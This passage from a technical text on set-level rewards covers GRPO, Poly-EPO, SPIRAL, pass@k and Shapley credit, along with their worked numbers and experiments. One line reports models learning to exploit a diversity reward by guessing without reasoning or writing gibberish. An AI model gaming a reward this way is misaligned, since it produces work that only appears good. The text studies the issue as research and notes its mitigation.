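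## One score shared by every output in a set

A reader who wants three different suggestions can judge them together and return a single score. The simplest way to train on that score is to give it to every output in the set, which is called broadcasting. Broadcasting is a poor way to fit a reward model, but using the shared score as the reward in a policy gradient gives the correct gradient on average.

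### Why broadcasting works on average

When $n$ outputs are independent draws, the log-probability of the set is the sum of their log-probabilities. The policy gradient formula for one output therefore extends to the whole set:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(y_1,\dots,y_n)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[v(y_1,\dots,y_n)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

A training program computes the right-hand side when it gives every output the reward $v$ and adds up the results. Broadcasting is therefore an unbiased way to raise the expected set score, even if the score isn't additive and the developer doesn't know the judge's aggregation rule.

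Broadcasting gives each output, on average, the policy-dependent reward $g_\pi$, without anyone having to calculate it. In the earlier example with two ideas, that reward was 1.3 for $a$ and 1.7 for $b$ when the policy picked $a$ 70% of the time.

Sharing one score makes rewards noisy, because a poor output gets the same credit as the good outputs in its set. Suppose a set has eight answers, each correct half the time, and its score is the number of correct answers. A correct answer receives 4.5 on average and a wrong one 3.5, but the other seven answers add noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. A wrong answer from one set has a higher reward than a correct answer from another 21% of the time. Larger sets make this worse, since the gap between the averages stays at 1 while the noise grows. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise but takes more computation.

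### How GRPO cancels a shared score

If one set fills the whole GRPO group, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero, whether the judge gave the set 0.9 or 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also zero, doesn't help. Arabi and colleagues prove this for scores that measure how well a group matches a target distribution.

The problem is harder to notice when outputs also have rewards of their own. Suppose one of four answers is correct and the developer adds the group's diversity score, 0.5, to every reward. The rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but the advantages are the same as they would be without the diversity score. Accuracy may rise as usual during training even though the diversity score has no effect.

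Rewards that differ within the group can also lose part of their effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a bonus for each output's average distance from the others in its group. An unusual output raises the others' bonuses as well as its own. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, so the increase in the others' bonuses counts against the unusual output. The bonus has no effect in groups of two, has a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight, and stays below half at any group size.

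If the developer adds the bonus to each output's own reward, and distance is the same in both directions, a larger coefficient corrects the average update. The coefficient must be multiplied by 3 for groups of four and by 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two. If the developer instead multiplies each output's quality by the bonus, changing the coefficient generally can't correct the average update at any group size.

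### Comparing several groups for the same prompt

A shared score still affects training if the developer samples several groups for each prompt and subtracts the mean over all of them. For example, if two groups of four outputs score 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, so each output in the first group gets an advantage of 0.2 and each output in the second gets −0.2. With $M$ groups, subtracting the mean multiplies the average update from the shared score by $1-1/M$, which is 0 for one group, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for eight. With two groups, a shared score therefore loses about half its weight relative to rewards for single outputs.

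*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to train models that design molecules and proteins. All the groups for one prompt form a supergroup. The method scores each group's diversity and compares that score with the average of the other groups. If the group scores above that average, members that add more diversity get more of the credit, and if it scores below, members that add less get more of the blame.

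Suppose a group contains two identical molecules and one different one, and diversity is the share of pairs that differ. The group scores 0.67. Another group has three identical molecules and scores 0. Plain broadcasting would give all three members of the more diverse group an advantage of 0.33, including the duplicates. With the method's softmax temperature set to 1, the different molecule gets a reward of 1.61 and each duplicate gets 0.19, which keeps the group's average at 0.67. After the program subtracts the supergroup mean of 0.33, the different molecule has an advantage of 1.28 and each duplicate has −0.14. (The method also multiplies all advantages by a constant, here 1.2.)

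Dividing the score unevenly changes the average update even when the group's average reward stays the same, because it adds a further push towards outputs that increase diversity. Training therefore no longer follows the exact gradient of the expected diversity score. The uneven division still seems to be useful in practice. In an ablation on small molecules, a shared diversity score alone improved the trade-off between usefulness and diversity, and dividing the score unevenly improved it further.

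Ye and colleagues compared the supergroup method with GRPO at the same number of samples per prompt. They scaled usefulness and diversity from 0 to 1, tried a range of sampling settings, and measured each model's distance from a perfect score on both. For molecules that should bind to a given protein, the distance was 0.38 with the supergroup method and 0.75 with GRPO. For proteins, it was 0.35 with the supergroup method and 0.65 with GRPO. For small molecules with no target, the difference was much smaller, at 0.255 against 0.268, and a method that selects diverse training batches did almost as well as the supergroup method, at 0.258.

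Using several groups is not always enough to reduce the error. Arabi and colleagues used four groups of 64 to match a target distribution, and the error did not fall.

### Set reinforcement learning

In Hamid and colleagues' definition of set reinforcement learning, every output in a set must receive the same advantage, which is the set's score minus a baseline shared by the whole set. Training therefore compares whole sets and never distinguishes between outputs in the same set.

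Their first algorithm, Poly-PPO, trains agents that take many steps, such as one that follows instructions in a simulated grid of rooms. It resets the simulation to selected earlier moments and runs it several times from each one. It then groups these runs into sets and scores each set by multiplying its average reward by the share of runs that are distinct. Two runs count as distinct unless they visit exactly the same rooms.

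Hamid and colleagues tested Poly-PPO on five grid tasks against two standard algorithms, each with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions. Poly-PPO had the highest success rate on three tasks and was within a percentage point of the best on the other two. On a task that involves reaching an object, for example, it succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. When the agents started from different rooms, Poly-PPO did best on all five tasks. In another test, agents had to find triangles in a hidden graph. Standard PPO found 84 valid triangles and Poly-PPO found 77, but only 48 of standard PPO's triangles were distinct, compared with 76 of Poly-PPO's.

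The method works only where a simulation can return to an earlier state, and sampling enough runs from each state can take a lot of computation. The first restriction isn't a problem for language models, because a developer can send the same prompt any number of times.

### Poly-EPO: averaging over subsets

Orney and colleagues adapted the method to language models in Poly-EPO. Sampling many separate sets for each prompt would be expensive, so they draw $N$ outputs and form overlapping sets of size $n$ from them, with $n$ smaller than $N$. Each set's advantage is its score minus the average score $\bar v$ of all the sets. An output's advantage, which they call its marginal set advantage, is the average over the sets that contain it:

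$$A_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_i|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal{G}_i}\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_i$ is the collection of sets that contain output $i$. The developer can use $A_i$ in GRPO in place of the usual advantage. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting update is unbiased up to a constant factor, which is $N/n - 1$ when the program uses every possible set. If $n = N$, the factor is zero and the cancellation happens again.

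The main experiment used eight outputs per prompt and scored all 70 sets of four, so each output appeared in 35 sets. A language model sorted the eight outputs into clusters by reasoning strategy in a single call, and scoring the 70 sets then took only arithmetic. A set's score is its share of correct answers times its number of distinct clusters, divided by $n$.

Poly-EPO was used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems. This model was compared with one trained with ordinary GRPO and another trained with GRPO plus a bonus for outputs from small clusters. Poly-EPO improved coverage, the share of test problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, by up to 20%. With 32 or more attempts, both GRPO models did worse than the model before training. Part of Poly-EPO's lead over GRPO with the bonus may come from the partial cancellation that Gao and colleagues describe,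 because the bonus also depends on the rest of the group.

Orney and colleagues also trained a smaller model on two tasks with unlimited correct approaches, such as finding a point on a given curve. The model soon settled on one approach when trained with GRPO, but found more than five times as many when trained with Poly-EPO.

### When a wrong answer earns credit

Poly-EPO can reward a wrong output more than a correct one. Suppose the program draws four outputs and forms sets of three. Three of the four outputs are correct and use the same strategy, and the fourth is wrong and uses a different one.

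| Set | Share correct | Diversity | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct outputs (one such set) | 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 | −0.083 |
| Two correct outputs and the wrong one (three such sets) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.444 | +0.028 |

The average score is 0.417. The wrong output appears only in the mixed sets, so its advantage is +0.028. Each correct output appears in two mixed sets and the all-correct set, so its advantage is $(0.028+0.028-0.083)/3 = -0.009$. Training therefore makes the wrong output more likely and the correct ones less likely.

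Orney and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to keep trying a promising strategy before it has produced a correct answer. For example, a model learning to solve a programming problem with a better algorithm may fail its first tests, and ordinary training would push it back to a slow method that already works. Multiplying diversity by accuracy limits the risk, because a set with no correct answers scores zero however varied it is. They also point out that a fixed bonus for novelty stops helping wrong answers once the model is accurate enough, whereas their score can keep rewarding them.

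The wrong answer gets credit because of the diversity term, not because the outputs share a score. *Set Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues) shows that a wrong output never has a positive expected advantage when the set score depends only on whether at least one answer, or the majority answer, is correct.

Continued credit for wrong answers is a disadvantage if the model has nothing left to discover. Suppose it has only one correct strategy and one wrong one, and picks the correct one with probability $s$. The expected score is

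$$\frac{2s-s^n}{n}$$

This is highest at $s = (2/n)^{1/(n-1)}$, which is 0.82 for sets of three and 0.79 for sets of four. The highest-scoring policy gives a wrong answer about one time in five, even if the model could always be right. A second correct strategy reduces the incentive to give wrong answers but may not remove it. If the model uses two correct strategies equally often, adding a wrong answer lowers the expected score for sets of three (from 0.58 to 0.56) but raises it for sets of four (from 0.47 to 0.52).

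This is acceptable if a program will check many attempts and keep a correct one. It may also do little harm if users see the answer chosen by majority vote. In Orney and colleagues' tests, majority votes over Poly-EPO's answers were at least as accurate as those over GRPO's. But if each user gets one answer and nobody checks it, as with a question about a drug dose, the developer should not reward variety among wrong answers.

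A simple change is to count only the strategies that led to correct answers. In the example, the mixed sets then score 0.222, so the wrong output's advantage becomes −0.028 and each correct output's becomes +0.009. But this change also removes the reward for exploring strategies that haven't worked yet.

Models can also exploit the diversity term. During training, they sometimes learned to guess the answer without any reasoning or to write gibberish. The clustering model therefore puts such outputs in a separate cluster, which does not count towards diversity.

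### Answers that serve as raw material

In some systems, users never see the individual outputs. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several independent solutions to a problem, then read them and write a final answer. Only the final answer gets a reward. The score of a set of solutions is the chance that the model turns them into a correct final answer. *SPIRAL* estimates this chance by sampling several final answers from the same set.

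Each solution gets its marginal set advantage, as in Poly-EPO. Each final answer is compared only with others that the model wrote from the same set. A solution with the wrong result can therefore get credit if it contains an idea that the model uses in a correct final answer. Unlike in Poly-EPO, a solution gets no credit merely for being different.

Hamid and colleagues compared SPIRAL with GRPO on maths problems, using the same number of tokens per problem in training. When the trained models repeatedly combined their own solutions, SPIRAL's accuracy was up to 13.5% higher. The SPIRAL model also needed up to 11 times fewer attempts to reach the same chance of solving a problem at least once. With a single, longer solution or a majority vote, the two methods performed about the same, so the benefit depends on how the developer uses the trained model.

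### Do leave-one-out baselines change the objective?

A leave-one-out baseline gives each output the set's score minus the score of the set without that output, so members of the same set can get different advantages. Orney and colleagues do not allow such baselines in set reinforcement learning, and the SPIRAL paper calls them "strictly precluded", both on the grounds that they break the shared credit. Other researchers, including Gao and colleagues, use them for set scores.

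The two approaches have the same objective. Let $b_i$ be any quantity that does not depend on output $i$. It may depend on the other outputs, because they are independent draws. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

Subtracting $b_i$ from output $i$'s reward therefore leaves its expected gradient unchanged, as with an ordinary baseline, even if every output has a different baseline. The score of the set without output $i$ meets this condition. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the same condition for ordinary rewards, and Gao and colleagues prove the result for rewards that depend on the group.

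The name "leave-one-out" can be misleading here. RLOO, a common algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the other outputs from output $i$'s reward, and with ordinary rewards that average does not depend on output $i$. When every output receives the set's score, the average equals that same score, which does depend on output $i$, so the subtraction gives zero. To leave output $i$ out, the developer has to score the set again without it.

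Poly-EPO's own advantage is also a leave-one-out comparison. If the program uses every possible set, the overall average $\bar v$ is a weighted average of $F_i$, the mean score of sets that contain output $i$, and $F_{-i}$, the mean score of sets that don't. The advantage is then

$$A_i = F_i-\bar v = \Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\big(F_i-F_{-i}\big)$$

In the example above, sets with the wrong output score 0.444 and the set without it scores 0.333. The advantage of 0.028 is a quarter of the difference, 0.111. Since $F_{-i}$ does not depend on output $i$, it is the kind of baseline that the definition excludes.

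The SPIRAL paper gives a better argument against leave-one-out scores as measures of credit. Credit can come from a combination of outputs, and there may be no standard way to divide it. If two outputs are identical, for example, removing either one may leave the score unchanged even though the set needs one of them. Shapley values are one attempt at a fairer division. But a baseline only has to be independent of the output whose reward it adjusts, so it does not have to measure credit fairly.

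The choice of baseline does affect noise. In the example with eight answers and a score that counts the correct ones, subtracting the expected score of 4 gives advantages with a mean square of 2. Subtracting the score without output $i$ gives an advantage of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean square is 0.5. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, analyses set scores that depend on the share of correct outputs. It shows that adding a leave-one-out baseline to broadcasting leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the noise vanish as the set grows. However, a leave-one-out baseline can add noise if the score without an output poorly predicts the score with it.

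Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the proof. Their method, Team-GRPO, rewards each output based on how much it changes the group's average reward. It performed about as well as set-based methods wherever those methods could run. On a test of varied answers to open-ended requests, it scored 1.16 points higher than GRPO for the usefulness of the whole set with two outputs per prompt, and 0.56 points higher with eight.

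The best method therefore depends mostly on how many sets the developer can score. If the diversity measure compares pairs of outputs, the program can compute leave-one-out scores from distances it already has. This also works when the set is the whole group, whereas Poly-EPO needs extra outputs. If a judge has to read each set, leave-one-out baselines for a set of eight take eight more judgments. With human judges, it may be cheaper to collect one score for each of several separate sets and accept the extra noise.

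## Judgments that depend only on the best or worst output

If a program can check every output, and a set's score is the score of its best member, scoring more sets requires no more checks. Once the program has checked 16 answers to a maths problem, it can calculate the score of all 12,870 possible sets of eight. Because every output's score is known, the developer can calculate the reward each output should get without inferring hidden labels, which was necessary with maximum pooling.

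### Pass@k and the expected maximum

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent outputs is correct. If each output is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 20% of the time has a pass@8 of 83%. To estimate pass@k from $n$ outputs, of which $c$ are correct, the program takes the share of all subsets of size $k$ that contain a correct output:

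$$\hat\rho(n,c,k) = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting $p = 1/4$ into the first formula instead gives 0.44. This shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average.

Pass@k describes the current policy. It does not predict or limit how well the model can do after training, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

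When outputs have graded scores, such as the share of tests a piece of code passes, the equivalent measure is the expected maximum, or max@k, which is the average score of the best of $k$ outputs. For example, if four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, they form six pairs. The best score is 0.9 in three pairs, 0.5 in two and 0.4 in one, so the estimate for $k=2$ is $(3\times0.9+2\times0.5+0.4)/6 \approx 0.68$.

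### From subsets to single outputs

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn pass@k into a reward for each output. Like Poly-EPO, their method gives the score of each subset of size $k$ to all its members and averages over the subsets. A correct output makes every subset that contains it succeed, and it belongs to a share $k/n$ of all subsets. A wrong output belongs to just as many, but those subsets succeed only if one of the other $k-1$ members is correct. The rewards are therefore

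$$r_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if output } i \text{ is correct}\\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\,\hat\rho(n-1,c,k-1) & \text{if output } i \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The second factor for a wrong output is the pass@$(k-1)$ estimate from the other $n-1$ outputs. The table shows the rewards for four outputs with $k=2$ and the advantages after GRPO subtracts the group mean.

| Correct outputs | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
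|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, any two of the four outputs include a correct one, so every pair scores 1. Pairs containing a correct output therefore score no higher than pairs containing the wrong one, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens whenever fewer than $k$ outputs are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time can still improve its pass@2, but it learns only from groups that happen to have one or two correct outputs.

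As with Poly-EPO, the developer has to sample more than $k$ outputs, because subtracting the mean multiplies the average update by $1-k/n$.

### Why pass@k can rise while pass@1 falls

The gradient of pass@k for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

This gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one, so the two objectives never conflict on a single prompt, but they weight prompts differently. With $k=8$, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 3.8, and one that it solves half the time has a weight of 0.06. Ordinary training gives every prompt a weight of 1, and the weight here is higher than that only for prompts with a success rate below about 26%.

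Pass@1 and pass@k conflict when a change that helps one prompt hurts another. Suppose the answer is A for 60% of the questions of some type and B for the rest, and the model can't distinguish them. Always answering A gives the highest pass@1, 60%, but a second attempt adds nothing. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, pass@1 falls to 52% but pass@2 rises to 76%, the maximum. Pass@k rewards variety when the model is uncertain. If the model can identify the correct answer, giving it every time is best under both objectives.

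Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on the MATH collection of competition problems, sampling 16 outputs per prompt. They used a version of the rewards with a different baseline, described below.

| Training objective | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ (ordinary training) | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| $k=4$ | 21.3% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| $k=8$ | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
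| $k=16$ (the whole group) | 19.5% | 39.3% | 44.8% |

Training for $k=8$ instead of $k=1$ raised pass@16 by 5.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 points. Training for $k=16$ did worse than $k=8$ even on pass@16, probably because 16 outputs contain only one set of 16, which makes the gradient noisy.

On harder tasks there may be no trade-off. On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, ordinary training of the same model stalled at a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2%. Training for $k=8$ reached 26.7% and 44.5%. Walder and Karkhanis think the pass@k reward helped the model explore, and the model did solve 84% of the puzzles at least once during training, compared with 12% with ordinary rewards.

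They also tried annealing $k$ (changing it during training), with $k=8$ for the first 1,500 steps and $k=1$ after that. The resulting model had a higher pass@k than one trained the ordinary way for every $k$ above 1, with no loss of pass@1. Annealing is a sensible default for a developer who wants the exploration but will show users a single answer.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between pass@8 and pass@1 by training a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model for pass@8 in five separate runs. Average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives were almost unrelated at the start, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. By the end the similarity was −0.25, so a step that raised pass@8 tended to lower pass@1. A developer can compute this similarity during training and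 reduce $k$ when it turns negative.

### Reshaped advantages and better baselines

Other researchers had changed GRPO's advantages directly to favour pass@k, without deriving the change from its gradient. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show that the two approaches are closely related. Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct outputs in a group, and choose any smooth function $F$ of the success rate. The advantages

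$$A_i = F'(\hat p)\,(r_i-\hat p)$$

then raise $F(p)$, at least when the group is large. Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Setting $F(p) = p$ gives ordinary training, and $F(p)=1-(1-p)^k$ gives training for pass@k. GRPO's division by the standard deviation corresponds to $F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The reshaped advantages that they analyse, from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, correspond to $\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$.

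This function rises whenever pass@k does, so a perfect policy maximizes both, but the two weight hard prompts differently. With $k=8$, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets 61 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate under direct training for pass@8, and about 8 times the weight under the reshaped advantages. The reshaped advantages may suit a developer who doesn't want to lose most of the signal from moderately easy prompts. The equivalence holds only when the group is much larger than $k$, and in small groups the reshaped update is biased.

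In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a baseline that subtracts from each subset's score the score of the same subset without output $i$. A wrong output then always gets 0, and a correct output gets 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 in the three rows of the first table. In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive the same rewards for pass@k by a different method. They aim to stop "hitchhiking", in which a poor output gets credit because a good one is in its set.

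As with other leave-one-out baselines, the average gradient is still correct. But no reward is negative, so training raises the probability of the correct outputs it samples and never directly lowers the probability of the wrong ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a further baseline that makes the advantages in every group sum to zero. The advantage of output $i$ is then the average score of subsets with it minus the average score of subsets without it, the same comparison that underlies Poly-EPO's advantage. With one correct output out of four and $k=2$, the advantage is 1 for the correct output and −0.33 for each wrong one. These are four times the advantages in the first table, and Takashiro and colleagues prove that the ratio is constant for any given $n$ and $k$. A developer can therefore use the original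 formula, let GRPO subtract the mean, and adjust the learning rate. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives similar rewards for max@k, including for outputs sampled from an earlier version of the policy.

Takashiro and colleagues compared the corrected advantages with the uncorrected ones when training for $k=2$. With the correction, the estimated gradient variance on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 77.4% lower by the end of training. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, pass@256 was 2.4% higher on this model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary GRPO was still competitive with only a few attempts per problem.

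### The worst of k

The lowest of several scores is the highest of their negatives with the sign changed:

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_k) = -\max(-r_1,\dots,-r_k)$$

The developer can therefore reverse the sign of every score, apply the max@k formula, and reverse the signs of the resulting rewards. The table shows the results for the four graded outputs above, with $k=2$ and the group mean subtracted.

| Score | Ordinary advantage | Best of two | Worst of two |
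|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.11 | +0.03 |

The best-of-two reward is the same for the outputs that scored 0.2 and 0.4, since neither is likely to be the best of a pair. The worst-of-two reward is the same for the outputs that scored 0.5 and 0.9, and it mainly discourages the output that scored 0.2.

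For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the worst-of-k score is the probability that all $k$ are correct, $p^k$. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls this pass^k and estimates it as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ when $c$ of $n$ outputs are correct. The weight on a prompt is $kp^{k-1}$, which is largest for prompts that the model nearly always solves. If only one of four outputs is correct and $k=2$, every pair contains a wrong output, so the prompt gives no training signal. A model that is rarely right would learn almost nothing, so it makes sense to start with ordinary rewards and raise $k$ once most outputs are correct.

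Very rare failures are a problem even for a good model. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, only 1.6% of groups of 16 outputs contain a harmful one, and the other groups give no information about such failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second sampler to find low-reward outputs more often.

A related objective, conditional value at risk, is the average reward of the worst fraction of outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how earlier researchers used it to train language models to avoid low-reward responses. The worst quarter of outputs and the worst of seven draws both have an average percentile of 12.5, but conditional value at risk weights the whole quarter equally, while the worst-of-seven objective puts the most weight on the very worst outputs.

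*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-of-k to prepare a model for attackers who resample until they get a harmful response. It first replaces each response's score with its percentile $u$ among 100 responses from a reference model. The reward is then $-e^{-10u}$, which is −0.61 at the 5th percentile, −0.08 at the 25th and nearly zero above the median. Removing the worst responses therefore raises the average reward far more than improving good ones does. For best-of-k, the reward is $e^{10u}$.

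These rewards stay fixed during training, whereas the subset rewards depend on the current policy. Balashankar and colleagues prove that a suitable fixed reward exists when the objective is to beat the reference model without moving too far from it. The exponential is a convenient approximation to that reward. In their harmlessness test, the worst of four responses from the model trained with their method beat the worst of four from the reference model up to 5% more often than with the best alternative method.

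### Which one an overseer should want

A best-of-k reward doesn't penalize bad outputs if the set also contains a good one. If seven of eight answers recommend a dangerous dose and the eighth is right, the set scores 1, the same as a set of eight right answers. Lowering the scores of the dangerous answers to −100 doesn't help, because the maximum is still 1.

Like Poly-EPO's credit for wrong answers, judging a set by its best output is acceptable only if a reliable check selects the output before anyone uses it. Failed attempts must also do no harm. Searching for a proof that a program can verify meets both conditions. If every user gets a different output, or attackers can choose among outputs, the overseer should judge the set by its worst output.

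Agents that act on real systems often fail the second condition. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 47.5%. Many failed runs ended normally after changing records, so a company that retried until one run succeeded could be left with the errors from the failed runs.

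The check also has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 29% of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. Training for pass@k puts the most weight on prompts like this, so much of the reward goes to wrong answers. When the scores come from a noisy reward model, taking the maximum also favours outputs whose scores are too high. The top score among 16 equally good outputs will be too high by 1.8 standard deviations of the noise, on average.

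An overseer who wants exploration but can't accept harmful attempts can use both kinds of reward. The program applies the pass@k formula to correctness, then subtracts a fixed penalty from each harmful output. A correct answer elsewhere in the set can't cancel the penalty, because the program subtracts it after taking the maximum. The developer has to allow for GRPO's mean subtraction, which shrinks the two parts by different amounts. With 16 outputs and $k=8$, the average update from the pass@k part shrinks by half, while the average update from the penalty shrinks by a sixteenth.

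## Dividing a set's score by each output's contribution

When a score depends only on the best or worst output, a program can calculate the score of every subset from the scores of single outputs. For most other set scores, someone has to judge each subset separately. A developer who has the resources to re-score subsets can base each output's reward on how much adding it changes their scores.

### Three credit rules

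Let $Y$ be a set of $m$ outputs, let $v(S)$ be the score of any subset $S$, and let the empty set score 0. The simplest credit for output $i$ is its score alone, $v(\{i\})$. Its leave-one-out contribution is $v(Y)-v(Y\setminus\{i\})$. Its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, is the average amount it adds when the outputs join the set one at a time in a random order:

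$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq Y\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Suppose the score counts distinct ideas, and the set contains A, a copy of A, and B. Each output scores 1 alone. Removing either A or its copy leaves the set's score unchanged, while removing B lowers it by 1. The Shapley value averages what an output adds to the score over the six orders in which the set could form. A adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before its copy and nothing in the other three, so its average is 1/2. B adds 1 in all six, so its average is 1.

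| Credit rule | A | Copy of A | B | Total | After GRPO subtracts the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | −0.17, −0.17, +0.33 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the set's score of 2. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the last two rows give identical advantages. The rules differ more when every idea has copies. With three copies of A and two of B, every leave-one-out contribution is 0, but the Shapley value is 1/3 for each A and 1/2 for each B.

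### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

Leave-one-out credit comes from research on groups of agents that share one reward. Around 1999, Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewarding each agent with the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that agent. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. Later researchers call these difference rewards. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which the subtracted term can be anything that the agent's own move doesn't affect. Any move that raises the agent's reward then raises the group's result by the same amount.

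*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) instead subtracts the group's average result over the actions the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The agent's action is replaced rather than removed, so the method never requires scoring a smaller set. In the example, suppose the policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%. If a fresh draw replaced B, the expected number of ideas would be 1.3, so B's credit is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7. If a fresh draw replaced either copy of A, the set would still have two ideas, so each copy's credit is 0.

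### What training on each rule optimises

Suppose the policy draws $m$ outputs independently and the score ignores their order. Let $V_k$ be the expected score of $k$ outputs. The gradient of $V_k$ is a sum of $k$ terms, one per output, and these are equal by symmetry:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(y_1,\dots,y_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\nabla_\theta V_k$$

If each output's credit is its score alone, each contributes $\nabla_\theta V_1$ to the average update, and the total is $m\nabla_\theta V_1$.

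Leave-one-out credit subtracts a score that doesn't depend on output $i$, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, as with any valid baseline. Each output contributes $\nabla_\theta V_m/m$ in expectation, and the $m$ outputs together contribute $\nabla_\theta V_m$.

For the Shapley value, an output is equally likely to take each of the $m$ places in a random order. In place $k$, its credit is the score of the first $k$ outputs minus the score of the $k-1$ before it. The subtracted score again drops out, which leaves $\nabla_\theta V_k/k$. Averaging over the places and adding up the $m$ outputs gives

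$$m\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k}\nabla_\theta V_k = \nabla_\theta\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{V_k}{k}$$

Leave-one-out credit therefore trains the policy for sets of exactly $m$ outputs, while Shapley credit trains it for a mixture of all sizes up to $m$. If the score is additive, then $V_k = kV_1$ and all three rules give the same average update.

The earlier example shows the difference. The answer to a type of question is A in 60% of cases and B in the rest, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A set of two outputs scores 1 if it contains the right answer. The table gives the best policy under each rule.

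| Credit rule | Share of A answers | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Shapley | 80% | 56% | 72% |
| Leave-one-out | 60% | 52% | 76% |

Leave-one-out credit is the better choice if users always get the whole set. If some users will see only one or two outputs, Shapley credit is better because it loses less accuracy on small sets.

The rules also differ in how strongly they favour hard prompts. When a set of eight outputs needs at least one correct answer, leave-one-out credit gives a prompt with a 10% success rate 61 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, the same ratio as direct training for pass@8. Shapley credit gives it only 2.9 times the weight.

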